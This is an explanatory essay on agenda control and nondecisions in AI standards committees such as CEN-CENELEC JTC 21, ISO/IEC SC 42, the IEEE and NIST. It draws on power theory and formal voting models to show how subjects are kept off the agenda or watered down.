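# Agenda control and nondecisions in the making of AI safety standards

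## What is a nondecision, and who writes AI standards?

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are published documents that set out how organisations should build, test, document and supervise AI systems. Committees of experts write most of them. Companies refer to these standards in contracts, public buyers refer to them in tenders, and EU law attaches a legal benefit to following some of them, so they increasingly determine what counts as safe AI. A committee settles much of this before it votes, through which issues it takes up, which it postpones and which nobody raises. Political scientists use the term agenda control for the power to determine which proposals a body considers, in what form and in what order.

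A small example comes from CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which writes the European standards supporting the EU's AI Act. The committee set aside contributions it had received towards a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish its risk management standard sooner. One of its working groups planned to start the catalogue as a separate project in 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the European Trade Union Confederation provides the secretariat. The committee had ordinary reasons to hurry. At its Copenhagen meeting in November 2025, European Commission officials complained of significant delays, and the working group was still getting through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft. But someone who studied only the votes on the finished standard would learn nothing about the catalogue.

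### From city politics to the nondecision

The idea that power can lie in what never comes to a vote grew out of an argument about New Haven, Connecticut. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether a small elite ran the city. For each decision he studied in three contested fields (urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations), he recorded who initiated the proposal that passed, who vetoed someone else's, and whose proposal failed. He counted those with the largest share of successes as the most influential. Different groups prevailed in different fields, and Dahl concluded that New Haven had no ruling elite.

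Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz answered in 1962 with "Two Faces of Power", which Stone (2006) describes as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist. They objected that counting decisions covers only the conflicts that reached a decision. If A shapes a community's values and procedures so that only questions harmless to A come up in public, B loses without a contest, and Dahl's method records neither A's success nor B's defeat.

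Bachrach and Baratz built on a remark in E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), quoted in Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974, second edition 2005): "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." Schattschneider called this the mobilisation of bias, meaning that an organisation's rules and habits favour some conflicts and shut out others. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz described it as a set of values, beliefs, rituals and procedures that consistently benefit certain groups at the expense of others. They thought the bias usually benefits a minority but can also benefit a clear majority. It need not be deliberate. If a committee required every proposal to show demand from industry, the rule would favour subjects that firms already pay for, whatever its purpose.

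The meaning of "nondecision" has changed. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, described nondecision-making as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. They distinguished it from deciding not to act and from deciding not to decide. Their 1970 definition was wider and included any decision that suppresses or thwarts an open or latent challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. The suppression could happen before people voice a demand, while they still keep it among themselves, while it is on its way to the body that decides, or when officials carry out the decision.

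Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, objected that under this wording decision-makers commit a nondecision every time they win. This is a good objection, but it can be avoided by defining a nondecision more narrowly, as a choice, rule or practice that stops a demand before it reaches the point of formal decision. A committee that votes down a proposal has made a decision, but if the chair rules the same proposal out of scope and it never goes to a vote, that is a nondecision. The risk catalogue is a borderline case. The working group put it off but planned to come back to it, so "postponed" is the fairer word unless the project fails to appear.

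Nondecisions can occur without anyone plotting them. Bachrach and Baratz argued in 1970 that those who benefit from the existing order may be unaware that anyone wants to challenge it, and that simply supporting the established process tends to keep challengers out. But they held that there must be a grievance, either overt (already expressed and an issue within the political system) or covert (still outside the system but discoverable by an investigator). Where there is no conflict of either kind, they wrote, the presumption must be that people agree, and there can be no nondecision. The absence of a subject from an AI standard therefore proves little until one can find somebody who wanted it there. Bachrach and Baratz maintained that nondecisions can in principle be studied, because an observer can see the latent issue and the rules that bear on it, even if the nondecision itself is invisible.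 Wolfinger doubted that anyone could gather the data.

### The forms a nondecision takes

*Nondecision-Making* (Jordan-Zachery, 2018) surveys the concept and mentions threats of sanctions, the use of norms and rules, physical force, and silence from people who expect a bad reaction. Physical force has no obvious place in a standards committee, but the other forms do, and so does changing the rules themselves.

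A threat is the crudest of them. A large company might hint, for example, that its engineers will leave a working group if the group takes up a certain subject. According to Bachrach and Baratz, such a threat works only if the other members understand what the company wants, would rather give up the subject than lose the engineers, and believe that the company means it. A committee short of specialists would be easy to frighten in this way, and ETUC reported that Commission officials blamed JTC 21's delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. That shortage makes the committee vulnerable, but it is not evidence that anybody has exploited the vulnerability.

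More often an opponent can appeal to an existing rule or norm, arguing that the subject is out of scope, that another committee deals with it, that the deadline has passed, or that the field is too immature to standardise. Such appeals are hard to judge because they are often correct. Bachrach and Baratz's distinction between power and authority helps here. People yield to power when they fear what will happen if they refuse, and respect authority when the instruction seems reasonable by their own values. An expert who drops a proposal because the chair controls the next appointment is a victim of power, while one who drops it because it really does belong to a different committee is not, though the minutes might look the same in both cases.

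If the existing rules allow an unwanted proposal, those in charge can change them by narrowing a project's scope, adding a condition that new proposals must meet, or restricting who may submit one. In a passage that Lukes quotes, Bachrach and Baratz wrote that a person or group has power to the extent that it "creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts", consciously or not. A new barrier also outlasts the dispute that led to it, because it applies to every later proposal.

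People who expect to lose may also keep quiet. *Decisions and Nondecisions* takes its example from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small American town that they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves, and that by tradition the town settled every question by unanimous vote. So they decided to keep quiet, and nobody else made a decision. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions, after Carl Friedrich, and it makes voting records harder to interpret. A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like can get every one of them passed without having any power over it. Similarly, a committee may approve nearly every proposal because it is generous or because its members have learned what not to propose.

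Anticipation can also help the weaker side. Wolfinger pointed out that Springdale's village board gave way once a measure's backers had gathered enough support, to avoid facing a rival list of candidates at the next election.

Lukes called Dahl's approach the one-dimensional view of power and Bachrach and Baratz's the two-dimensional view. He added a third dimension, the power to shape what people perceive and want so that they never form a grievance. This is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. Lukes (2012) acknowledged that when no conflict is visible, it is difficult to know whether power has produced the agreement.

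### What a standard is, and how it acquires force

The two main international standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define a standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Many standards contain requirements, marked by the word "shall", against which an auditor can check an organisation. Standards bodies also publish guidance, such as technical reports, that sets no requirements. For example, JTC 21's draft EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems, while a technical report it is planning will explain how the various European AI standards fit together. When a committee moves a subject from requirements into guidance, its published documents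 still cover the subject, but a company cannot fail an audit over it.

Standards are in principle voluntary, but a company can make one binding on a supplier by contract, for example by requiring the supplier to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Public authorities can do much the same through procurement. If a tender requires conformity with a standard, bidders must meet it or, under EU procurement rules, prove that their own solution is equivalent. For a small firm, that proof may cost more than meeting the standard.

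EU product law adds a stronger mechanism. The European Commission sends the European standards bodies a standardisation request, which formally asks them to write standards on listed subjects. If a standard satisfies the Commission, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then gives a presumption of conformity, which means that a company that follows it counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers. Lawyers call such a standard a harmonised standard. A company may choose another route, but then it has to show that it complies with the law without an agreed standard to point to.

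The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Every harmonised standard needs an annex, known as Annex Z, that matches its clauses to articles of the regulation. ISO/IEC 42001, which JTC 21 put forward for adoption as a European standard, does not cover all of the AI Act's requirements on quality management, so the committee wrote EN 18286 to do so, as ETUC explained. If a harmonised standard omits something, the legal duty still applies, but companies and inspectors have to work out for themselves what it requires, and they are likely to give more attention to risks that the standard does describe.

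ISO and IEC define "consensus" as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. It need not mean unanimity. The committee's leadership is mainly responsible for judging whether opposition is sustained and whether the objectors are an important part of those concerned. The rule protects a minority against a text it cannot accept, but it does much less for a minority that wants to introduce a new subject, because one determined opponent can make the subject look like an obstacle to agreement. Springdale's unanimous votes had a similar effect on its school administrators.

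Most people who take part in ISO, IEC or European committees come through a mirror committee. This national committee, within a body such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, decides its country's position and sends experts to the international or European group. It may therefore drop a proposal without the international committee ever hearing of it. Outsiders see little of this because the texts are confidential while work on them continues. European standards later go through a public enquiry, in which anyone from a member country may comment on a draft, whether or not they belong to the national standards body. By then, however, the committee already has a scope and a full text, so it is late to ask for a new subject.

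### The four bodies

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the international subcommittee for AI standards. ISO and IEC set it up in 2017 under their joint committee for information technology. Its members are national standards bodies, and those that register as participating members have the right and the duty to vote. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, but its programme is broad. ETUC reported that in late 2025 SC 42 published a taxonomy of the information that makes AI systems transparent and was drafting standards on human oversight, AI-enhanced "nudging" of people's choices, and teamwork between humans and machines. An SC 42 standard has no special legal effect in the EU unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

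JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations, which created it in 2021. Much of its work responds to the Commission's standardisation request for the AI Act, so its agenda comes partly from outside. Its five working groups cover subjects from risk management to cybersecurity. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting in November 2025, along with observers from Japan and Canada. Organisations representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses also attended, as did several non-profit groups. JTC 21 shares some projects with SC 42 and adopts some of its texts.

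The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with members around the world. Its standards arm has no national delegations, so participants don't have to persuade a mirror committee first. People join a working group as individuals or, in some projects, companies and other organisations join as members. The IEEE began work on ethics in the design of autonomous systems early, and in 2021 it published IEEE 7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design, and IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems.

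NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a government agency within the Department of Commerce. Unlike a standards committee, it has no members whose consensus it must obtain. It asks for public comments and holds workshops, but its officials decide what to publish, within limits set by Congress, the president and the budget. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for instance, because Congress had ordered a voluntary framework in a law passed two years earlier. NIST's staff also sit on standards committees elsewhere, including SC 42. NIST itself holds no ballots, so anyone looking for nondecisions there has to examine statutes, executive orders and the choices of officials.

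## How can control of an agenda outweigh votes?

Bachrach and Baratz described how a rule or a habit can keep a subject from reaching a vote. Economists and political scientists have also built mathematical models of committees to calculate how much a member gains by controlling the agenda. The gain depends on details that sound minor, such as what happens if the committee agrees on nothing.

A hypothetical committee of nine national standards bodies must decide how strict an AI safety standard should be. Member 1 wants a strictness of 1, member 2 wants 2, and so on up to member 9. Having no standard counts as 0. Each member has one vote and prefers the option closer to its ideal, so member 4 prefers 6 (two points away) to 1 (three points away).

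### The result when anyone can propose

Black (1948), in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*, analysed committees of this kind, assuming an odd number of members and motions that fit along a single line. He also assumed that preferences are single-peaked, which means that each member has a favourite point on the line and likes motions less the further they lie from it on either side. Under these conditions, the favourite of the middle member, or median voter, beats every other motion by a simple majority. In the example, this is member 5. Members 5 to 9 vote for 5 against 4, and members 1 to 5 vote for 5 against 6. A majority therefore gains by amending any other text to 5, and no majority gains by changing it after that.

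A supermajority rule weakens the pull towards the centre. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, shows that under such a rule no amendment can defeat a text that lies between two pivotal members. When a two-thirds rule requires six votes out of nine, the pivotal members are 4 and 6. A draft that starts at 6 stays there because only five members prefer 5. Whoever writes the first text therefore has an advantage, even if everyone is free to amend it.

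"We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions," Black wrote, and he assumed that somebody had put them forward. But the median voter wins only if some member can bring the middle position to a vote.

### Keeping the project closed

Suppose the project cannot start unless member 2 agrees, perhaps because member 2 chairs the panel that screens proposals. Once the project opens, the members can amend the text freely, so member 2 can foresee that it will end at 5. That is three points from member 2's ideal, while having no standard is only two points away, so member 2 keeps the project closed. Members 3 to 9 all prefer 5 to no standard, but the committee's records contain no vote in which these seven of the nine members lost. This is gatekeeping, the use of agenda control to prevent a proposal from being considered at all.

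If member 3 were the chair instead, it would open the project, because 5 is two points from its ideal and 0 is three. Even a fairly cautious gatekeeper may therefore let a subject through, so anyone who suspects gatekeeping should check whether the supposed gatekeeper preferred nothing to the likely result.

The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins applied this reasoning to the US House of Representatives in *Setting the Agenda* (2005). They argued that the majority party, through its leaders and committee chairs, holds negative agenda control, the power to keep bills off the floor. Their model assumes that positions on each issue lie on a single line, that members know one another's preferences, and that the House can freely amend any bill that reaches the floor. The party blocks a bill whenever its own median member prefers present policy to the position of the House's median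 member. If member 2 in the example has the party's power, it blocks the revision of any existing standard below 5. It allows a revision only when the existing standard is stricter than 5, because the others would then relax it. Cox and McCubbins found that the majority party very rarely lost a final vote in the House, as one would expect if its leaders held back bills it would have lost on.

In *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking*, Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2013) object that the leading models of legislatures all give the minority party no rights or resources, though they differ about the majority's advantages. Their own model gives the minority some. The objection applies even more strongly to standards committees, whose consensus rules protect minorities.

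If member 2 could also prevent amendments, perhaps through a narrow scope that rules stricter clauses out of order, it would not need to close the project. It could propose a standard of strictness 2, and everyone would accept it, because member 1 finds 2 no worse than 0 and all the others prefer 2. The vote would be unanimous even though seven of the nine members consider the standard too lax.

### Making the only offer

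Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied take-it-or-leave-it offers. Their main case was a local official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject. They called this official the setter and assumed that the setter wants the largest budget that will pass. The model has a single vote in which everybody takes part and nobody trades favours. The setter knows exactly what each voter wants, and indifferent voters vote yes. If the proposal fails, a fallback set by law takes effect.

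If member 9 has this power and the fallback is no standard, at 0, it can get its own ideal adopted. A member whose ideal is *i* is *i* points from 0, so it accepts any offer up to 2*i*. Member 5 would accept up to 10, member 4 up to 8 and member 3 up to 6. Under simple majority, member 9 needs five votes. It can offer 9 and win because members 5 to 9 all prefer 9 to no standard. Even member 5 is closer to 9, which is four points away, than to 0, which is five.

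Under a two-thirds rule, member 9 also needs member 4's vote, so it can't pass a proposal above 8. At 8, member 4 is four points from either outcome and votes yes only because the rule is that indifferent members do.

Now suppose that a standard of strictness 3 already exists and stays in force if the offer fails. A member with an ideal *i* of 3 or more is *i* − 3 points from this fallback, so they accept anything up to *i* − 3 points above their ideal, or 2*i* − 3. Member 4 therefore accepts nothing stricter than 5. Under the two-thirds rule, member 9 gets only 5, the same result that free amendment would have produced under simple majority.

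| Votes needed | Member whose vote decides | Result if the fallback is no standard (0) | Result if the fallback is a standard of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (simple majority) | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 (two-thirds) | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 (unanimity) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The right-hand column illustrates Romer and Rosenthal's main result. The worse the fallback, the more the setter can extract, because voters have more to fear from a rejection. They concluded, paradoxically, that residents may be better off if officials can levy some taxes without their approval, because a "no" vote would then no longer close the schools. They suggested a test in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on its spending in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. If the model is right, districts that spent little in 1916 should have larger budgets today, other things being equal,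 whereas the 1916 figure should make no difference if budgets simply follow the median voter.

For a standards committee, the result implies that adopting a modest standard early can protect its supporters against a strict one later. Member 2 would find a standard of 3 slightly too strict, but once it is in place, member 9 can get only 5 instead of 8 under the two-thirds rule. Conversely, a committee that must meet a deadline and has nothing to fall back on gives its drafters a good deal of leverage.

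Romer and Rosenthal also saw advantages in controlled agendas. They pointed out that open competition between proposals can fail to reach a decision, while a single offer always produces one and saves effort. A committee chair who limits amendments late in a project could defend the practice on the same grounds.

### Choosing the order of votes

As long as the members disagree only about strictness, the order of votes makes little difference under simple majority and free amendment, because 5 beats everything else. It can matter a great deal when they disagree about more than one thing at once. Suppose the nine members can start only one new project, and the candidates are bias, security and human oversight. They divide into three groups of three:

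- Members 1 to 3 rank bias first, oversight second and security third.
- Members 4 to 6 rank security first, bias second and oversight third.
- Members 7 to 9 rank oversight first, security second and bias third.

Bias beats oversight by six votes to three, oversight beats security by six to three, and security beats bias by six to three. The chair can therefore get any of the three projects chosen by holding it back until the final vote, without casting a vote or changing any member's mind. To get the bias project chosen, for example, the chair puts oversight against security first, and then puts the winner, oversight, against bias.

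McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that such cycles are normal when options differ in two or more respects. He assumed simple majority rule and members who prefer whichever option is closest to their ideal point. Unless the ideal points are arranged symmetrically around one member, a chair can design a series of votes that leads from any starting point to any outcome, even one that every member likes less than some alternative. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences.

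The plan works only if the chair knows everyone's preferences and the members vote for the option they prefer at each step without thinking ahead. In the example, members 7 to 9 could spoil the plan by voting for security in the first round. Security would win that round and then beat bias, giving these members their second choice instead of their last.

Even without such foresight, moving a committee a long way takes many votes. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, measures this difficulty with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the members' ideal points on either side. The yolk marks the centre of opinion. Miller's chapter shows that a single vote can move the outcome away from this centre by at most twice the circle's radius. If the radius is half a point, moving the outcome ten points out takes at least ten votes, and the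 fastest routes jump back and forth across the committee, so somebody would notice.

Supermajority rules also limit how much the order of votes can affect the outcome. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no rival can defeat the average member's favourite outcome if a proposal needs 64 per cent of the votes. The example does not meet those conditions, because each project wins with two-thirds of the votes and a two-thirds rule therefore leaves the cycle intact. Requiring seven votes would break the cycle, but then no project could defeat another.

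Real institutions restrict the options further. Miller describes Kenneth Shepsle's idea of a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that the rules of procedure make stable. If a committee considers each clause separately and rejects amendments that affect other clauses, the median member's position on each clause prevails and the cycles disappear. But someone has to divide the text into clauses, and how they divide it can change the result.

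### How well do the models fit a standards committee?

Standards committees seek consensus, and none of the basic models represents this well. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, explain that opposition counts at ISO and IEC if the objecting national body supplies a technical rationale, and that committees have overruled objections that lacked one. In the table, the number of votes needed therefore depends on the leadership's judgement. If the leadership treats members 1 and 2 as serious objectors, member 9 can get no more than 2. If it dismisses both objections as unsupported, the other seven will accept 6. This is a difference of four points of strictness, whereas moving from simple majority to two-thirds lowered member 9's result by only one.

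The take-it-or-leave-it model fits the end of a project better than its beginning. According to Büthe and Mattli, ISO and IEC committees settle a standard's scope and basic principles in the early stages and its details later. A committee cannot return to a settled stage unless its members reject the draft outright. A national body that first sees the text late is therefore in much the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's residents. It can still ask for changes of detail, but if it dislikes the scope, it must accept the standard or try to stop the whole project.

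The gatekeeping model has one gate, but a real proposal passes through several, from the national mirror committee to the final ballot. If there were five gates and each independently let through four out of five proposals, only about a third would survive, although no single gate would look severe. However, Büthe and Mattli report that launching a new project at ISO or IEC is easy and that most initiatives come from below. If that also holds for AI, the contest may be less over opening a project than over defining its scope and writing its text.

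All these models also assume that proposals take no work to produce. Drafting a standard takes expert labour, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel. A subject can win approval and then stall because nobody has time to draft the standard, even if no member wants to stop it. Members who can afford to supply drafters therefore have some of the agenda setter's power, whether or not they sought it.

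Finally, members who lose in one body can sometimes take the subject to another. Suppose the majority in the example could obtain a standard of 6 elsewhere. Member 2 would then allow the project, because it prefers 5 from its own committee to 6 from a rival. If the rival would produce only 4, member 2 would still block the project. The threat to leave therefore works only when the other body would go further than the committee. The IEEE is an alternative for some AI subjects, since a proposal there doesn't need a national delegation's support. However, ISO and IEC coordinate their work so that each subject has a single standard between them, and a World Trade Organization agreement obliges governments to base technical rules on international standards whenever possible. Both arrangements make a loss at ISO or IEC more serious.

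### Why early information and national organisation matter

Büthe and Mattli drop the formal models' assumption that everyone knows what is on the agenda. They wanted to explain why European firms overwhelmingly approved of standard-setting moving to the international level while US firms were almost evenly split, even though both groups agreed that the move was happening. In their theory of institutional complementarity, influence at ISO and IEC depends on how well a country's own standards system fits the international one. A good national system tells its members about new projects early and combines their views into one position. Having one position matters because ISO and IEC committees try to accommodate each national body's technical objections. If a country's experts contradict one another, nobody can be sure that satisfying one of them will satisfy the country.

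European countries usually have a single national standards body, organised much like ISO, and can agree on a common position through CEN and CENELEC. The United States has several hundred competing standards organisations, with no overarching structure to make them agree. They share news about international projects only with their own members because they treat it as a commercial asset.

To test the theory, Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2001 and 2002 and received 1,385 usable responses. More than 11 per cent of European firms, but fewer than 7 per cent of US firms, typically heard of a relevant international standard during preliminary planning. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a firm could still influence the text, 83 per cent of European firms and just under 70 per cent of US firms had typically heard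 of it. Involvement, and early involvement in particular, was rated an important or very important reason for their successes by 79 per cent of European firms and 73 per cent of US firms. The first drafts of new standards also differed from existing practice more often for US firms than for European firms, so US firms tended to start from a worse position.

These are firms' own accounts of their influence in industries such as chemicals, steel and medical devices, given long before there was an AI committee. The survey also provides little evidence about subjects that nobody proposed. But a comparison with finance makes it harder to attribute the pattern to national wealth or power. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011; summarised in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, The Regulatory Review, 2011), Büthe and Mattli found that US interests tend to prevail in international accounting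 standards, where US institutions spread information and produce a common position, but tend to lose in product standards, where US institutions do neither.

An older dispute over skis shows how a standard can shut out companies that had no say in it. In 1986, at the request of Japan's young ski industry, a Japanese consumer safety body adopted a standard that no foreign manufacturer's skis met. The committee had excluded foreign manufacturers from its meetings. The official reason for the standard was that Japanese snow was different. The US and European governments challenged the standard under international trade rules and got it withdrawn, but by then that winter's sales season was effectively over.

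## How does a subject become a project at ISO/IEC and the IEEE?

Japan's ski committee could shut out foreign manufacturers because it chose who attended its meetings. ISO and IEC leave less to a committee's discretion, with written rules on who may propose a standard, how members vote on the proposal and when an unfinished project lapses. The current rules are in the 21st edition of the Directives, Part 1, a procedural manual (ISO/IEC, 2026). This edition took effect on 5 October 2026, a date set in an ISO circular (ISO, 2026). The edition replaced, among other documents, the separate supplement for JTC 1, the joint committee that oversees SC 42.

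### SC 42's scope and programme

SC 42's scope is "standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", together with guidance for other ISO and IEC committees that work on AI applications. This scope is so wide that it is hard to argue an AI risk falls outside it. An easier objection is that another JTC 1 subcommittee already covers the subject, since there are subcommittees for software engineering, information security and consumer privacy.

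The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, runs the secretariat of SC 42. Wael William Diab has chaired the subcommittee since its creation, and ISO lists his term as ending in 2027. A chair has no vote and may not act for a country, but judges whether the members have reached consensus and decides when a draft moves on. The secretariat nominates the next chair, and JTC 1's participating members must approve the nominee by two-thirds of the votes cast.

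The committee has five working groups, on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational approaches. It also runs six joint groups with other committees. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025), which covers the year to September 2025, lists two of the joint groups as new, one on conformity assessment and one on financial services. The plan reports 40 published documents and 61 active projects. Seventeen of the projects are new, including work on AI incident reporting, the risks of generative AI, and human-machine teamwork.

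A year earlier, the *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) reported 32 published documents and 44 active projects. These totals can't be used to count abandoned projects, because adding 17 to 44 gives exactly 61, as if no project had left the list, even though the committee published eight documents in the meantime.

Ideas for new work come from national bodies, partner organisations, public workshops and a yearly planning exercise in each subgroup. The planning results show which topics the subgroups consider urgent. In 2025 the data group put data management for AI agents in its 12-month plan, while the computational group left a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) for five or more years ahead. Some ideas also disappear from the plans. The foundational group's 2024 list included evaluation criteria and an evaluation method for trustworthy AI systems, but its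 2025 examples include neither. They may have moved to another group or lost their backers. No vote was needed to drop them because they had never become proposals.

A committee can also add subjects under pressure from above. In 2018, ISO's Technical Management Board, which supervises the technical committees, commented on the plans for SC 42. In response, the committee resolved at its first meeting to include societal concerns in its programme, and the board approved the change.

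### Who may propose a project

Under the Directives, a proposal within SC 42's scope can come from a national standards body, the committee's own secretariat, another committee, the Technical Management Board or one of its advisory groups, the chief executive, or an outside organisation with "category A" liaison status. A company, a university or an individual expert has to persuade one of these to propose it, which for most means going through the national mirror committee.

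Organisations with category A liaison status can propose a project without going through the mirror committee. ISO's list of these organisations includes Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the OECD, the Partnership on AI and the IEEE. The trade union confederation could therefore propose a project on AI at work in its own name, and SC 42 reports that the OECD proposed a project that is now in the programme. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Parliament are in category C, so they can take part in a working group but need somebody else to submit a proposal for them.

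The proposer must fill in a detailed form, justifying the need to standardise each aspect, identifying who would be affected, and pointing out every possible overlap with other bodies. They must also attach an existing document or at least an outline, and name a project leader. Since October 2026, the proposer must also assess how gender bears on the subject. A further requirement from that date is to show that the proposal fits the committee's strategic business plan or explain why it does not, so a subject missing from the plan can still be proposed but needs extra justification.

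The Directives call for "a substantial business case for the market relevance and need" of the proposal. This is a weaker example of the mobilisation of bias than the quotation alone suggests, because the list of suggested evidence is optional and includes societal and environmental benefits alongside trade and sales. The effort of preparing the case probably discourages more proposers than the Directives' wording does.

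Before submitting the form, the proposer must discuss it with the committee's leadership. The chair and secretariat then check that it is complete and compare it with the committee's scope and existing work. They may consult other committees, set up a temporary group to examine it, or attach their own comments and recommendations. The rules on proposals give them no express power to reject a complete form, and the review should take no more than two weeks. They therefore have less power than member 2 in the formal models, who could block a project indefinitely. But a discouraging first conversation may lead the proposer to drop the idea, and this would leave little record.

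### Putting a subject on the waiting list

A committee that is interested in a subject but not ready to standardise it can register a preliminary work item. The Directives provide this option for, among other things, emerging technologies that are not yet mature enough for a target date. Registration requires only a simple majority of the participating members who vote, and the item does not need a project team of its own. A committee can also use a preliminary item for contributions that don't fit its existing projects, which is partly why SC 42 registered one on methods for processing human language in October 2024.

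A preliminary item can be a real step towards a standard or a polite way to postpone one. Under the new rules, ISO and IEC automatically cancel any item that has not become a formal proposal within 24 months, and committees have until April 2027 to deal with older items. ISO says the limit is meant to test ideas early and stop items from lingering. That is reasonable, but it also means that a subject can disappear without anyone voting against it. If somebody still wanted the standard when the 24 months ran out, the cancellation would be a nondecision.

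### The ballot

Members vote on a proposal by correspondence over 12 weeks, which the chair can shorten to eight after consulting the secretariat, the chief executive's office and the proposer. A proposal for an international standard must pass two tests:

- Two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve it. Abstentions do not count, and neither do "no" votes that come without a written justification.
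- Enough of the members who approve it must also name experts to do the work. Committees with 17 or more participating members need at least five such members, and smaller committees need four. A committee may set a higher number.

SC 42 has 49 participating members, so at least five must vote for a proposal and name experts. Suppose that 20 vote yes, 4 vote no and 6 abstain. Abstentions are not counted, so the proposal has 83 per cent of the vote (20 of 24), well above the required two-thirds. But it still fails if only four of the 20 name experts. An offer of experts from a member that abstained would not help, because under the Directives only offers from members that voted yes count.

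The proposer then has two weeks to ask for a further four-week ballot to collect commitments from members that had voted yes, and one more commitment would save the project. The Technical Management Board can also lower the number of members required where few countries have the expertise. In March 2025 it let two proposals on ultrashort laser pulses go ahead with three members, according to ISO's *Resolutions adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2025* (2025).

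The expert rule unintentionally lets countries block a subject they support, by voting yes without nominating an expert. A yes vote costs nothing, but somebody has to pay an expert's salary and travel for up to three years. A subject can therefore fail with broad approval and hardly any opposition. The rule usefully keeps out projects that nobody would draft, but it also favours subjects in which companies or governments in at least five countries are ready to invest. Anyone looking for suppressed subjects should check both the vote and the number of experts nominated before blaming the countries that voted no.

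The written justification can also decide a close vote. With 20 votes in favour and 11 against, approval is 65 per cent and the proposal fails. If two of the 11 give no reasons, the secretariat removes their votes, and approval rises to 69 per cent. The secretariat may not judge whether a reason is sound, so a determined opponent can easily meet the requirement to give reasons.

A coalition of members can stop a project that the leadership cannot. But opponents have less power in the ballot on opening a project than in the later votes on its text, because a finished draft fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Opponents with 30 per cent of the votes cannot prevent a project from opening, but they can threaten to block its publication, which gives them good reason to take part in the drafting.

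### Requirements or guidance

A proposal that falls short of two-thirds might still go ahead as a different kind of document. ISO and IEC publish four main kinds, and the votes they require differ.

| Document | Vote to start | Vote to publish | Can it set requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | Two-thirds | Two-thirds, with no more than a quarter of all votes negative | Yes |
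| Technical specification | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Yes |
| Publicly available specification | Simple majority | Simple majority | Yes |
| Technical report | Simple majority | Simple majority | No |

All four need the same minimum number of members to name experts. The 20 members who lost the vote, despite outnumbering the 11 on the other side, could therefore begin a technical report on the same subject the next day. Supporters of a contested subject will often be tempted to settle for a technical report, even though it cannot contain even a recommendation.

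The same 20 members could also choose a publicly available specification, which can contain requirements. ISO and IEC reserve these specifications for urgent market needs. A specification must not conflict with an existing international standard, and the committee must convert it or let it lapse within six years. A simple majority can therefore publish requirements, though only temporarily. When a committee settles for a technical report, it is worth asking whether anyone proposed a specification instead.

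A project that starts as a standard can also end as a weaker document. If members cannot resolve technical problems in the draft in time, or vote it down at the enquiry stage, the committee can turn it into a technical specification. A technical specification can still contain requirements, so the document does not necessarily become guidance.

### Leaders, scope and deadlines

Once members approve a proposal, the committee assigns it to a working group and appoints a project leader, taking account of the proposer's nominee. The leader manages the drafting and normally runs the group's discussions of the project. The committee also appoints a convenor for each group, for terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms. Before each appointment, the secretariat must invite other candidates. Leaders and convenors must set aside their national positions. The group works by consensus.

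The proposer of an ISO/IEC project supplies the outline and nominates the leader, so it tends to have the advantage of writing the first text. A company that fears a strict standard may therefore do better by getting its country to propose a mild one than by opposing any standard on the subject.

The approved scope then limits what the draft can cover, and it is easier to narrow than to expand. The Directives require two-thirds of the votes for an expansion of scope or a significant technical change. They set no special majority for a reduction, so under the general rule a simple majority can apparently remove a topic, unless the cut amounts to a significant technical change. The two-thirds requirement protects members who approved a limited project from ending up with a much bigger one, but it also makes it hard to add something the original proposal omitted.

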